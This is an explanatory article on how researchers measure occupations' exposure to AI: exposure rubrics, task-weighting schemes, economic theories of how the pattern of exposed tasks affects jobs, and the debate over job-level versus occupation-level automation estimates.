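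The average occupation scores 0.14 on α, 0.30 on β and 0.46 on ζ under the human ratings, and 0.14, 0.34 and 0.55 under GPT-4's. Most of the measured exposure therefore depends on additional software. Under GPT-4's ratings, 86 occupations, including accountants and legal secretaries, reach the maximum ζ score, so ζ cannot rank them against each other.

Eloundou and colleagues use β unless they specify otherwise. It is easy to misread as the share of tasks that are exposed. In the example above, β is 0.45, but 70 percent of tasks are exposed in some way and 20 percent are exposed directly.

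### Old scores in current research

The three scores and two sets of raters make six versions, the number that BLS combined for its 2026 categories. The scores also remain a standard input in other research. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, trace their use in later studies, including one of chatbot adoption in Denmark and one of employment, wages and hours in the United Kingdom. They argue that people who reuse the scores often leave out the limitations that Eloundou and colleagues stated. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's β ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models.

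Repeating the ratings with newer models would update them, but different models give quite different levels of exposure under the same rubric.

Descriptions of the scores can also be imprecise. The scores in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) probably include credit for additional software, although the paper defines exposure as the share of tasks that language models "with simple interfaces and general training" could affect, which sounds like α. The scores average 0.741 for computer and mathematical occupations, whereas α averages only 0.14 across all occupations. A reader who took 0.741 as the share of tasks that a plain chatbot could speed up would overestimate that share considerably.

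### Choosing the weights

To get from tasks to an occupation, researchers multiply each task's score by a weight and add up the results. If task *i* in occupation *k* has the score *s*<sub>ik</sub> and the weight *w*<sub>ik</sub>, the occupation's score is

*S*<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>ik</sub> · *s*<sub>ik</sub>, where Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>ik</sub> = 1

For β, each *s*<sub>ik</sub> is 0, 0.5 or 1. The weights are a separate decision, and researchers have made it in many ways.

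The simplest choice is to weight all tasks equally, as Eloundou and colleagues do for some of their results. Each task in a 20-task occupation then counts for 5 percent of the score, whether workers do it every hour or once a year. The score also depends on how finely O\*NET divides the work. If the database lists three kinds of record-keeping separately and all haircuts as one task, record-keeping counts three times as much as cutting hair. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the relative importance of tasks has curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

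Another scheme gives core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. In an occupation with eight core and four supplemental tasks, each core task gets 10 percent of the total weight and each supplemental task gets 5 percent. This reduces the influence of marginal tasks, but all core tasks still count the same.

Some researchers weight tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings, but this makes little difference to occupation scores. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which rates how well AI could learn tasks through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), found a correlation of 0.9995 between its importance-weighted and unweighted occupation scores. Eloundou and colleagues also found no significant change when they weighted tasks by importance. The ratings may differ too little within an occupation to change its score much. A task rated 5 gets only 1.67 times the weight of a task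 rated 3.

Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Working with AI* (2025), widen the differences between tasks by weighting each one by 2<sup>importance</sup> multiplied by the share of workers who call it relevant. If two tasks are equally relevant, an importance rating of 5 carries four times the weight of a rating of 3. But importance ratings still don't measure time spent. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, point out that barbers rate both sterilizing instruments and cutting hair as highly important, though they probably spend far longer cutting hair. A professor may spend much of the week on email and consider it unimportant.

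The natural weight for estimating how much working time AI could affect is each task's time share, the fraction of working time spent on it. O\*NET does not record time shares, so researchers have to estimate them.

### Time shares from frequency answers

*Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates time shares from two questions in the O\*NET survey. Workers first say whether a task is part of their job. Those who say yes then choose one of seven frequencies, which Bouquet and Sheffi convert into occurrences per year.

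| Survey answer | Assumed occurrences per year |
|---|---|
| Not part of the job | 0 |
| Yearly or less | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 |
| More than monthly | 24 |
| More than weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times daily | 780 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

Suppose that 80 percent of workers in an occupation do a task, half of them daily and half more than weekly. The expected number of occurrences per worker is

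0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104) = 145.6

A task's share is its yearly frequency divided by the total for all tasks in the occupation. Farm labor contractors, for example, have seven tasks in the data. Supervising workers occurs about 471 times a year and has a 24 percent share, while taking workers to their work sites occurs about 116 times and has a 6 percent share. Equal weights would give each task 14 percent.

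These are shares of occurrences. They equal shares of time only if every task in the occupation takes equally long each time it is done. Bouquet and Sheffi assume this because O\*NET has no data on duration. The assumption looks doubtful for paralegals. In O\*NET's ratings, the typical answer is "more than yearly" for trial preparation and "daily" for preparing legal documents, which would give document preparation 65 times the weight of trial preparation. But preparing for a single trial can take weeks. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may underweight infrequent tasks that take a long time.

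They tested the assumption by making every nonroutine task longer than every routine one. When nonroutine tasks were twice as long, the original shares accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the new ones. When they were five times as long, this fell to 56 percent. They argue that frequency affects the shares more than duration does, because frequency ranges from 1 to 2,080 occurrences a year, while durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. The test lengthens all nonroutine tasks by the same factor, so it does not examine the case where the rarest tasks are also the longest.

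The results show that equal weights describe most occupations poorly. On average, the three largest tasks account for about 31 percent of an occupation's work. In an occupation with 19 tasks, the median number, equal weights would give any three tasks only 16 percent.

Bouquet and Sheffi then combined the shares with GPT-4's exposure labels from 2023 and with US survey data on hours and earnings in 2024. They measured employment in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one.

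| Exposure of task | Share of employment | Share of wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 33% |
| Direct | 15% | 15% |
| Tool-dependent | 42% | 52% |

The paper's main finding is that tasks exposed only through software built on language models account for about 52 percent of the wage bill but 42 percent of employment. Adding directly exposed tasks brings the totals to about 67 percent of the wage bill and 57 percent of employment.

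The gap of ten percentage points arises because better-paid occupations have more tool-dependent work. It does not show that employers pay more for the tool-dependent part of a job, because Bouquet and Sheffi divide each occupation's total pay among its tasks in proportion to their shares. An hour of filing is therefore assigned the same pay as an hour of analysis within the same occupation. Both figures come from the same task labels, but 42 percent applies to the number of workers and 52 percent to labor costs.

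Bouquet and Sheffi checked their frequency-based shares against wages. With these shares as weights, occupations that concentrate work in fewer tasks pay about 6 percent more per standard deviation of concentration, after controlling for routine work and workers' characteristics. With importance weights, the same calculation gives about 4 percent less, and with core and supplemental weights it shows no clear relationship. The results show that the weighting schemes are not interchangeable, but they are weaker evidence that the frequency-based shares are correct, since Bouquet and Sheffi say that specialization could in theory raise or lower wages.

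### Adding the length of each task

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate the missing durations. They first asked a language model how long one occurrence of each task takes, but combining its answers with O\*NET's frequencies gave more hours than people work. They then asked GPT-5.2 the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer each time, and used the answers to rank the tasks in each occupation.

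The next step is to find durations that fit both the ranking and a working day. If a worker does task *i* on average *f*<sub>i</sub> times a day and each occurrence takes *d*<sub>i</sub> hours, the durations must satisfy

Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> · *d*<sub>i</sub> = 7

The total is seven hours, not eight, to leave time for breaks and for activities that O\*NET does not list. Many sets of durations could meet these conditions, so the researchers chose the one with the largest gap between the longest and the shortest task. They report that making the durations as equal as possible instead did not substantially change their conclusions. In 64 percent of occupations, no set of durations fit the full ranking, so they dropped part of it.

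To check the ranking, they asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers, to compare tasks in the same way. The model-based ranking matched the workers' combined ranking about as closely as a typical individual worker's ranking did. This supports the order of the durations but not their size. Nobody has measured the time shares for most of the 876 occupations.

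The new weights change some scores a lot. The figures below use an updated version of the 2023 rubric, and in the first column core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones.

| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Massage therapists have several exposed tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records, but spend most of their time on other work. Actuaries have many unexposed tasks that involve people, such as negotiating contract terms and testifying before public agencies. They are estimated to spend most of their time analyzing statistics and calculating premiums, which are exposed tasks.

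Time weights lower the exposure of most occupations but raise it for the most exposed. They also replace 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that leave the list are clerical or customer service occupations, including bookkeeping clerks and telemarketers, and their replacements include actuaries, statisticians and economists. The 25 least exposed occupations stay the same. Newspapers and government reports have repeated lists of the most exposed occupations, and a policymaker who used one to direct retraining money would help different people depending on the weights.

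Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared their estimates with O\*NET's frequency ratings. The two rankings of tasks were significantly correlated in only 131 of 876 occupations, and in those the correlation was negative on average. If that is right, frequency alone is a worse guide to time than Bouquet and Sheffi's tests suggest. This is a little puzzling, because frequency multiplied by importance matched the estimates fairly well for core tasks, with a significant correlation in 575 occupations. Choosing the solution with the largest gap in durations may also favor long, rare tasks. The case for including duration is strong, but the exact shares are uncertain.

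### Two occupations with the same score

A small example shows how the credit for tool-dependent tasks and the time weights work together. Occupation A has four tasks, all tool-dependent. Occupation B also has four, of which two are directly exposed and two are unexposed. With equal weights and half credit for tool-dependent tasks, the scores are

A: 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

B: 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5

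The scores are equal, but they react differently when the assumptions change.

| Credit for tool-dependent tasks | A | B, equal weights | B, exposed tasks take 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (α) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Half (β) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Full (ζ) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Occupation A's score depends entirely on the credit given to tool-dependent tasks, which is a judgment about software that may not exist yet. Better time data would not change it, because all four tasks have the same score. Occupation B has no tool-dependent tasks, so its score depends only on the task weights. If its two exposed tasks take 80 percent of the time, its score rises to 0.8.

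Occupations with equal β scores can also differ in how much time they could save. Suppose each task in both occupations takes a quarter of the working time. Halving the time spent on exposed tasks would save a quarter of the working time in B with the model alone. In A it would save half, but only once someone had built software for all four tasks. An employer deciding what to do this year might reasonably rank B above A, while a government planning for the next decade might rank A above B.

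### How cut-offs shape headlines

In the best-known results of Eloundou and colleagues, about 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures come from the same β scores, so the share of workers reported as affected by language models depends on the cut-off.

The wording also presents β as a share of tasks, although tool-dependent tasks receive only half credit. If one in five of an occupation's tasks is tool-dependent and the rest are unexposed, its β is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which reaches the lower cut-off. If 90 percent are tool-dependent and the rest are unexposed, its β is 0.45, so the occupation does not count among those with half of their tasks exposed.

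With the cut-off fixed at 0.5, the number of workers in occupations that score above it depends heavily on how much credit tool-dependent tasks receive. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated this number from GPT-4's 2023 ratings.

| Credit for tool-dependent tasks | Share of workers, Eloundou and colleagues | Number of workers, Mouchel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (α) | 3% | 5.5 million |
| Half (β) | 19% | 36.2 million |
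| Full (ζ) | 49% | 74.1 million |

The 36.2 million workers are 27.7 percent of the total, well above 19 percent, probably because GPT-4 labeled more tasks as tool-dependent than the human raters did. The count is especially sensitive to the credit near the usual setting. Raising the credit from 0.25 to 0.5 more than triples the count, from 10.5 million, because many occupations consist largely of tool-dependent tasks and cross the threshold together. The abstract of the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs* gives figures for both extremes: roughly 1.8 percent of jobs have over half of their tasks affected by language models alone, and just over 46 percent do when current and likely future software is included.

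As with the BLS categories, counting workers above a cut-off separates occupations that hardly differ. The label of a single minor task could make the difference between a score of 0.49 and one of 0.51. Tomlinson and colleagues avoid such counts in *Working with AI* and consider comparisons between occupations more meaningful. Their scores can show that one kind of work is more suited to AI than another, but not how many workers are exposed.

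## What the pattern of exposed tasks within an occupation adds

Task scores show whether AI helps a little with every task in an occupation or takes over some tasks completely, which a single occupation score does not. Since 2025, economists have proposed several reasons why this pattern could cause occupations with the same average score to fare differently. These theories rely on different facts about tasks, and O\*NET records only some of those facts.

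### Mean and concentration of exposure

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured how the AI that individual US companies adopted between 2010 and 2023 related to their workers' tasks. They started with LinkedIn profiles, because people who build AI systems tend to describe them there. One JPMorgan employee, for example, listed models that forecast risk and fraud in car, card and home lending. They used a language model to extract more than a million uses of AI from about 500,000 positions. They then compared each use with each O\*NET task, and linked the two if their meanings were more similar than those of 95 percent of all pairs. A task's exposure at a company is the share of the company's AI uses linked to it.

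This measure combines exposure with adoption, since it covers only AI that the company has developed. It also varies by employer. Accountants at JPMorgan and Walmart have the same O\*NET tasks but can have different scores because the two companies built different systems.

Two statistics then describe each occupation at each company. Let *ξ*<sub>j</sub> be the exposure of task *j*, and *ω*<sub>j</sub> its O\*NET importance rating, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The mean and the concentration of exposure are

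*μ* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *ω*<sub>j</sub> · *ξ*<sub>j</sub>

*c* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *ω*<sub>j</sub> · (*ξ*<sub>j</sub> − *μ*)<sup>2</sup>

The mean is the usual weighted average of task exposure within an occupation. Concentration is the variance of exposure across those tasks, which is zero when all tasks are equally exposed. Suppose two occupations each have four equally important tasks.

| Occupation | Exposure of the four tasks | Mean | Concentration |
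|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

For B, the concentration is 0.25 × (0.3<sup>2</sup> + 3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup>) = 0.03. Hampole and colleagues multiply both statistics by log(1 + *N*), where *N* is the company's number of AI uses, so that companies that use AI heavily count for more.

In the model, better AI lowers the price of software that can do a particular task. Workers in B move their time from the first task to the other three, which makes them more productive overall. Workers in A have no unaffected tasks to move to. The model therefore predicts that higher mean exposure reduces employment and that, for a given mean, more concentrated exposure increases employment.

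These predictions hold only if software can replace labor within a task more easily than one task can replace another within the occupation. Software must also replace labor more easily than one occupation can replace another within the company. Otherwise, cheaper work from the exposed occupation could increase demand for it enough to offset the loss. Workers must also be able to shift their time between tasks, which may be hard if clients or machines set the pace.

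Existing databases contain enough information to calculate both statistics from any set of task scores, and the ILO already uses the spread of scores in its exposure categories. Scores from the 2023 rubric need careful interpretation, however. An occupation with four tool-dependent tasks, each scored 0.5, has a concentration of zero, while one with two directly exposed and two unexposed tasks has a concentration of 0.25. But if developers build the necessary software for only two of the first occupation's tasks, its exposure may become as uneven as the second's.

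### How large the two effects are

Hampole and colleagues first tested whether AI replaces labor in exposed tasks. They compared the skills requested in job postings across tasks within the same occupation, company and year. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, demand for the related skills fell by about 2 percent over the next five years. Postings show what employers want rather than how workers spend their time, but the result is consistent with effort moving toward less exposed tasks.

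The effect on employment is harder to isolate, because companies choose where to use AI. They might use it where workers are scarce, for example, and the scarcity alone could change employment there. The researchers therefore looked for differences in AI adoption that had little to do with a company's own plans. State Street and BNY Mellon are similar financial companies, but between 2005 and 2009 State Street hired mainly from universities in New England, and BNY Mellon from those in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If graduates of one group of universities later went into AI work more often, the company with ties to that group could adopt AI more cheaply. Hampole and colleagues used these earlier hiring patterns to predict how much AI each company would adopt. They used the AI uses of all other companies to predict which of that company's tasks AI would affect.

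The table gives the estimated change in an occupation's employment at a company over five years when each measure rises by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Ordinary regressions | Using the hiring patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | −5.7 to −8.7% | −10.4 to −15.6% |
| Concentration | +1.3 to +1.9% | +7.5 to +9.1% |
| Company's overall use of AI | +10 to +11% | almost +20% |

In the preferred estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure reduces employment by 14.5 percent, while the same increase in concentration raises it by 7.5 percent. An occupation one standard deviation higher on both measures would lose about 7 percent of its employment, roughly half what its mean alone would suggest. Occupations that are high on one measure tend to be high on the other, with a correlation of 0.67.

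The signs are the same in every version, so the direction of the effects seems fairly secure. The size of the concentration effect is much less certain. It is four to seven times as large with the hiring patterns as without them. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement error, since a company with few AI uses gives a noisy estimate of concentration. That's plausible, but anyone who doubts the hiring-pattern method is left with an offset of less than 2 percent. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, offers some reassurance. It predicted adoption from employees' moves between companies instead of from universities, and got similar results of about −14 and +8 percent.

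Concentration also distinguishes occupations with similar mean exposure. For example, AI that automates customer service exposes sales managers and telemarketers about equally on average, but it affects fewer of the sales managers' tasks, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

The study covers publicly traded companies and leaves out computer and mathematical occupations, whose workers often build the AI. Its data end in 2023, so most of the systems are older tools for forecasting, fraud detection and similar work. The same adjustment could well happen with language models, but there is little reason to expect effects of the same size.

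### Tasks whose quality multiplies

Hampole and colleagues assume that a worker can, to some extent, make up for doing less of one task by doing more of another. In some jobs this is barely possible. For example, a legal brief with excellent arguments but invented citations may be worthless. Economists call production in which one failed task can ruin the whole product an O-ring technology, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

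Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model work in which the qualities of all tasks multiply and the worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among them. Suppose there are three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of time the worker gives it. With equal shares, output is

1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037

Now AI takes over one task at a quality of 0.3, slightly worse than the worker's 0.33. The worker can give half of the time to each remaining task, and output becomes

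0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075

Output doubles even though the AI does its task less well than the worker did. If AI also takes over a second task at the same quality, output rises by a further 20 percent, to 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.09. If the AI's quality were 0.1, handing over even the first task would reduce output to 0.025. The benefit of automating a task therefore depends on how well AI does it and on what happens to the other tasks.

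In their more general model, Gans and Goldfarb find that companies may have to automate several tasks together or none, even when AI improves gradually. They also find that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, because the remaining tasks become bottlenecks, and doing them well raises the value of everything else. They conclude that averages of task exposure overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

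The conclusion depends on that condition. A paralegal's brief may be worthless if its citations are wrong, but a badly kept calendar doesn't make the brief worse. To apply the theory, researchers would need to know which tasks multiply and how well AI performs each of them, and O\*NET records neither. The 2023 rubric doesn't supply this information either, because it requires equivalent quality. Under that requirement, the first task in the example might not count as exposed, even though handing it to AI doubles output.

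### Chains of adjacent tasks

The order of tasks can also matter. A data scientist might find data, analyze them and draft a report. If AI does only one of these tasks, the data scientist has to give it instructions and check the result. If AI does all three in a row, the data scientist may only need to check the report. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call such a sequence an AI chain in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*.

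Let *t* be the time a worker needs to instruct the AI once and check the final output, and let *q*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the AI succeeds at task *i*. If the worker repeats the chain until every task in it succeeds, the expected time is

*t* / (*q*<sub>1</sub> · *q*<sub>2</sub> · … · *q*<sub>n</sub>)

Adding a task to the chain adds no checking time, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. The formula assumes that failures are independent and that the worker notices them in the final output. The second assumption may be optimistic, since a report based on the wrong data can look good.

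One of the paper's examples compares two jobs with the same tasks in a different order. Each job has ten tasks, and each task takes five hours by hand or one hour to delegate to AI and check. AI always succeeds at five of the tasks and succeeds at the other five 10 percent of the time. Without AI, either job takes 50 hours.

- If easy and hard tasks alternate, the worker delegates each easy task separately and does the hard ones by hand, which takes 5 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 30 hours.
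- If the five easy tasks come first, one chain covers them all, and the job takes 1 + 5 × 5 = 26 hours.

Both jobs have the same mean and the same concentration of exposure, so neither statistic can distinguish them.

Chains can also include tasks that a worker does faster than AI. Suppose that a task with a success rate of 16 percent lies between two easy ones. Delegating it alone would take 1/0.16 = 6.25 hours on average, longer than the five hours it takes by hand. But doing it by hand splits the sequence, so the three tasks take 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 hours. A single chain takes 6.25 hours, so the worker delegates all three.

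This directly conflicts with Gans and Goldfarb. In their model, the one task that AI does badly can become a bottleneck that raises the worker's income. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, AI may do that same task as part of a chain. Which prediction applies depends on how reliable the AI is. At a success rate of 10 percent, a single chain would take ten hours, and the worker would keep the hard task. As AI improves, a bottleneck that protects a worker's income could therefore vanish quite suddenly, even if the occupation's average exposure hardly changes.

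To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues needed the order of tasks in each occupation, which O\*NET does not record. They asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable sequence. They then marked the tasks that people performed with Claude, according to Anthropic's usage data. Runs of neighboring AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than in random reshuffles of the same tasks. Among occupations with the same share of directly exposed tasks, those with more scattered exposed tasks had a smaller share of tasks done with AI. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, they were more likely to be done with AI in occupations where the neighboring tasks were also done with AI.

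These results fit the theory, but the data don't show any actual chains. Two neighboring tasks count as a chain even if different people did them in unrelated conversations. The language model may also have placed similar tasks next to each other, and similar tasks tend to suit AI equally well. Comparing similar tasks across occupations reduces this second problem but doesn't remove it. When the researchers tried ten other prompts, the resulting sequences put roughly 80 percent of task pairs in the same order on average, and the main patterns remained. The sequences are therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that anyone works in that order, and a paralegal who manages calendars and meets clients probably has no fixed sequence.

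AI can also change which tasks belong to a job. In another example from the paper, a company needs two tasks done, and a worker's pay rises with the skills the job requires. The first task takes four hours at a pay rate of 2, and the second takes two hours at a rate of 4. Passing the work from one person to another costs the first worker five more hours. Two separate jobs then cost

2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26

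A single job costs (2 + 4) × (4 + 2) = 36, because the company pays for both skills all the time. If AI reduces each task to two hours at a rate of 2, separate jobs cost 2 × (2 + 5) + 2 × 2 = 18 and a single job costs (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. The company would now merge the jobs, and a score based on the old task lists would describe two occupations the company no longer has. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that ignoring such changes can bias estimates of how exposure affects workers in either direction. Exposure scores alone can't reveal the direction of the bias, so researchers would have to observe how companies redraw jobs after they adopt AI.

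### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the outcome depends on which tasks disappear. Their examples are accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did many routine tasks that computers could take over, such as reconciling bank statements or compiling inventories. A measure of exposure would therefore have given them similar scores. But accounting clerks still had to solve problems that required specialized knowledge, while inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing goods.

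| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Their explanation assumes that more expert workers can do everything less expert workers can, but not the reverse, and that each worker has to do all the tasks in the occupation that machines have not taken over. The most demanding of these tasks therefore determines who can enter the occupation. When a machine takes over that task, more people qualify, employment rises and wages fall. When it takes over the easy tasks, the work becomes more demanding on average, wages rise and fewer people qualify. The theory would be less useful for occupations in which an employer can easily give the one difficult task to a specialist.

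Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared, and estimated the expertise of each task from its vocabulary. Rare words that belong to a recognizable field, such as masonry or ornithology, indicate specialized knowledge. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to have rising wages and falling employment relative to others, while those that lost expert tasks tended to have the opposite. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them.

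Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, which is that computers made the clerks so productive that companies needed fewer of them. The evidence also concerns four decades of computerization, not AI. Still, the distinction is easy to apply to newer technology, and exposure alone can't capture it. The lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (Autor, 2026) give ride-hailing as an example of technology that removes expertise while the labor may remain, and accounting as an example of technology that removes supporting tasks while the expertise remains.

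Autor and Thompson's theory contradicts Hampole and colleagues even when the mean and concentration of exposure are equal. Suppose AI takes over one of four equally important tasks and does not affect the other three. The mean and concentration are the same whichever task it takes over. The table shows the predictions of Hampole and colleagues relative to an occupation with the same mean exposure spread evenly across tasks, and those of Autor and Thompson relative to the average occupation.

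| Task that AI takes over | Hampole and colleagues | Autor and Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| The most expert | Higher employment, higher pay | Higher employment, lower pay |
| The least expert | Higher employment, higher pay | Lower employment, higher pay |

Employment and pay rise together in the first model because better-paid jobs attract more workers, but they move in opposite directions in the second because expertise limits who can apply. The two studies don't settle which model is right, since one follows employment within companies over five years and the other follows whole occupations over four decades. Both could be right for their own period, because less expert workers take time to enter an occupation. A useful test would add the expertise of the exposed tasks to the regressions of Hampole and colleagues. O\*NET doesn't rate the expertise of individual tasks, but the vocabulary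 method works on its task statements, so most of the data already exist.

### Which workers gain when the mix of tasks changes

In all of these models, people who do the same job at the same company are equally good at its tasks. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) drops this assumption. Suppose two office clerks divide their time equally between processing information and dealing with customers, and their pay depends on their average skill, weighted by time. One has a skill of 80 in processing and 40 with customers, and the other has the reverse. Both average 60 and earn the same. If AI takes over the processing and both clerks spend all their time with customers, the first clerk's average falls to 40 and the second's rises to 80. Their pay moves in opposite directions even though they share an occupation, with the same average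 exposure and the same concentration of exposure.

The calculation requires data on how skilled individual workers are at each type of task, which no occupational database contains. O\*NET rates the abilities that an occupation requires, not those of the people in it. Freund and Mann therefore estimated skills from the wages and job choices of people in a long-running US survey, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979. If someone has worked first as a software engineer and then as an economist, their wage as an engineer indicates how well they code, and their wage as an economist then indicates how well they write. Freund and Mann also grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each category. One category takes up more than half of the time in only 2 percent of occupations, so most workers would have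 other tasks to turn to.

They then used the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues to project what would happen if language models automated the most exposed categories, which mainly involve processing information. In the projection, office and administrative workers who are especially good at processing information leave for other occupations and earn less. Those who are better with customers or at coordination stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who move into the exposed occupations from elsewhere, because they no longer need the skills that had kept them out.

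As a result, average wages in the most exposed occupations rise, even though many of the people who worked in them before the change end up worse off. A researcher who compared occupational averages before and after would see the higher wages but miss the losses, because the people who lost have left. According to Freund and Mann, the same comparison would be less misleading for industrial robots, because workers' skills differ less in the tasks robots take over than in those exposed to language models.

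These projections come from a model that holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. If AI made office work much cheaper, that price could fall and reduce the gains of those who stay. The skill estimates also assume that people choose the occupation in which their skills earn them the most. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, since the direction depends only on clerks with the same job title being good at different things.

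## Differences between workers who share an occupation

People with the same job title may also do different work, which scores built on O\*NET cannot show. In the 2010s, there was a public debate about how much this matters. When researchers measured individual jobs instead of whole occupations, the estimated share of US jobs at high risk of automation fell from 38 to 9 percent.

### How 47 percent became 9 percent

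The argument started with Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated how many US jobs computers and robots could take over. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, using their O\*NET descriptions. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They chose only occupations whose label they felt confident about.

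To extend these labels to all 702 occupations in their data, they used nine O\*NET ratings that describe what machines found difficult at the time:

- perception and manipulation, from finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces
- creative intelligence, from originality and knowledge of fine arts
- social intelligence, from social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others

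They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to estimate the probability that each occupation was automatable. They trained it on half of the labeled occupations and tested it on the rest, where it ranked an occupation labeled automatable above one labeled non-automatable about 89 percent of the time. The classifier could therefore reproduce the researchers' judgments, but this test does not show whether those judgments were right.

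Finally, Frey and Osborne counted the workers in each range of automation probabilities. High-risk occupations, those above 0.7, employed 47 percent of US workers. Those between 0.3 and 0.7 employed 19 percent, and low-risk occupations, those below 0.3, employed 33 percent. Paralegals were in the high-risk group and lawyers in the low-risk group. Frey and Osborne thought high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", but they did not try to predict how many would be.

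A probability of 0.7 is the estimated chance that machines could do the whole occupation, not the share of its tasks they could do or of its workers they could replace. The 47 percent therefore includes everyone in a high-risk occupation, whatever their own job involves. Frey and Osborne acknowledge that their estimates do not capture variation within occupations.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, tried to account for differences between workers who share an occupation. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which workers report what they do in their own jobs. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities vary with the tasks workers report, then used the result to predict a probability for each job. They estimated that an average of 9 percent of jobs across 21 countries were automatable, with national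 figures ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

Their follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), compared the two approaches more directly. For the United States, the occupation-based approach gave 38 percent and the job-based approach gave 9 percent, other things equal. The fall from 38 to 9 percent is therefore due to the change from occupations to jobs. The gap between 47 and 38 percent must have other causes, probably including the switch to a different survey and classification.

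Nedelkoska and Quintini produced another estimate for the OECD in 2018. Their study covered 32 countries, according to the Pathways Commission's *Making sense of predictions about new technologies* (2019). The Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation and the future of work* reports that they found 14 percent of jobs at high risk and a further 32 percent at a risk of between 50 and 70 percent.

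| Estimate | Coverage | Level | Share at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | United States | Occupation | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues | United States | Occupation | 38% |
| Arntz and colleagues | United States | Individual job | 9% |
| Arntz and colleagues | 21 OECD countries | Individual job | 9% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | 32 OECD countries | Individual job | 14% |

### Why the figure fell

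Arntz and colleagues attribute the fall to real differences between jobs. *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, an essay from the German think tank Das Progressive Zentrum, explains that many jobs include tasks that are hard to automate, and that workers in the same occupation seem to specialize in different ones. One bookkeeper might mostly enter invoices, for example, while another mostly negotiates with clients who haven't paid. A description of a typical bookkeeper could miss the negotiating and make both jobs look automatable.

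But differences between jobs do not necessarily lower the number of high-risk jobs. In the example below, each occupation's probability is the average of its jobs' probabilities, and a job is high-risk if its probability is above 0.7.

| Occupation | Workers | Average | Individual jobs | High-risk, by occupation | High-risk, by job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.75 | 50 at 0.9, 50 at 0.6 | 100 | 50 |
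| B | 100 | 0.6 | 50 at 0.8, 50 at 0.4 | 0 | 50 |

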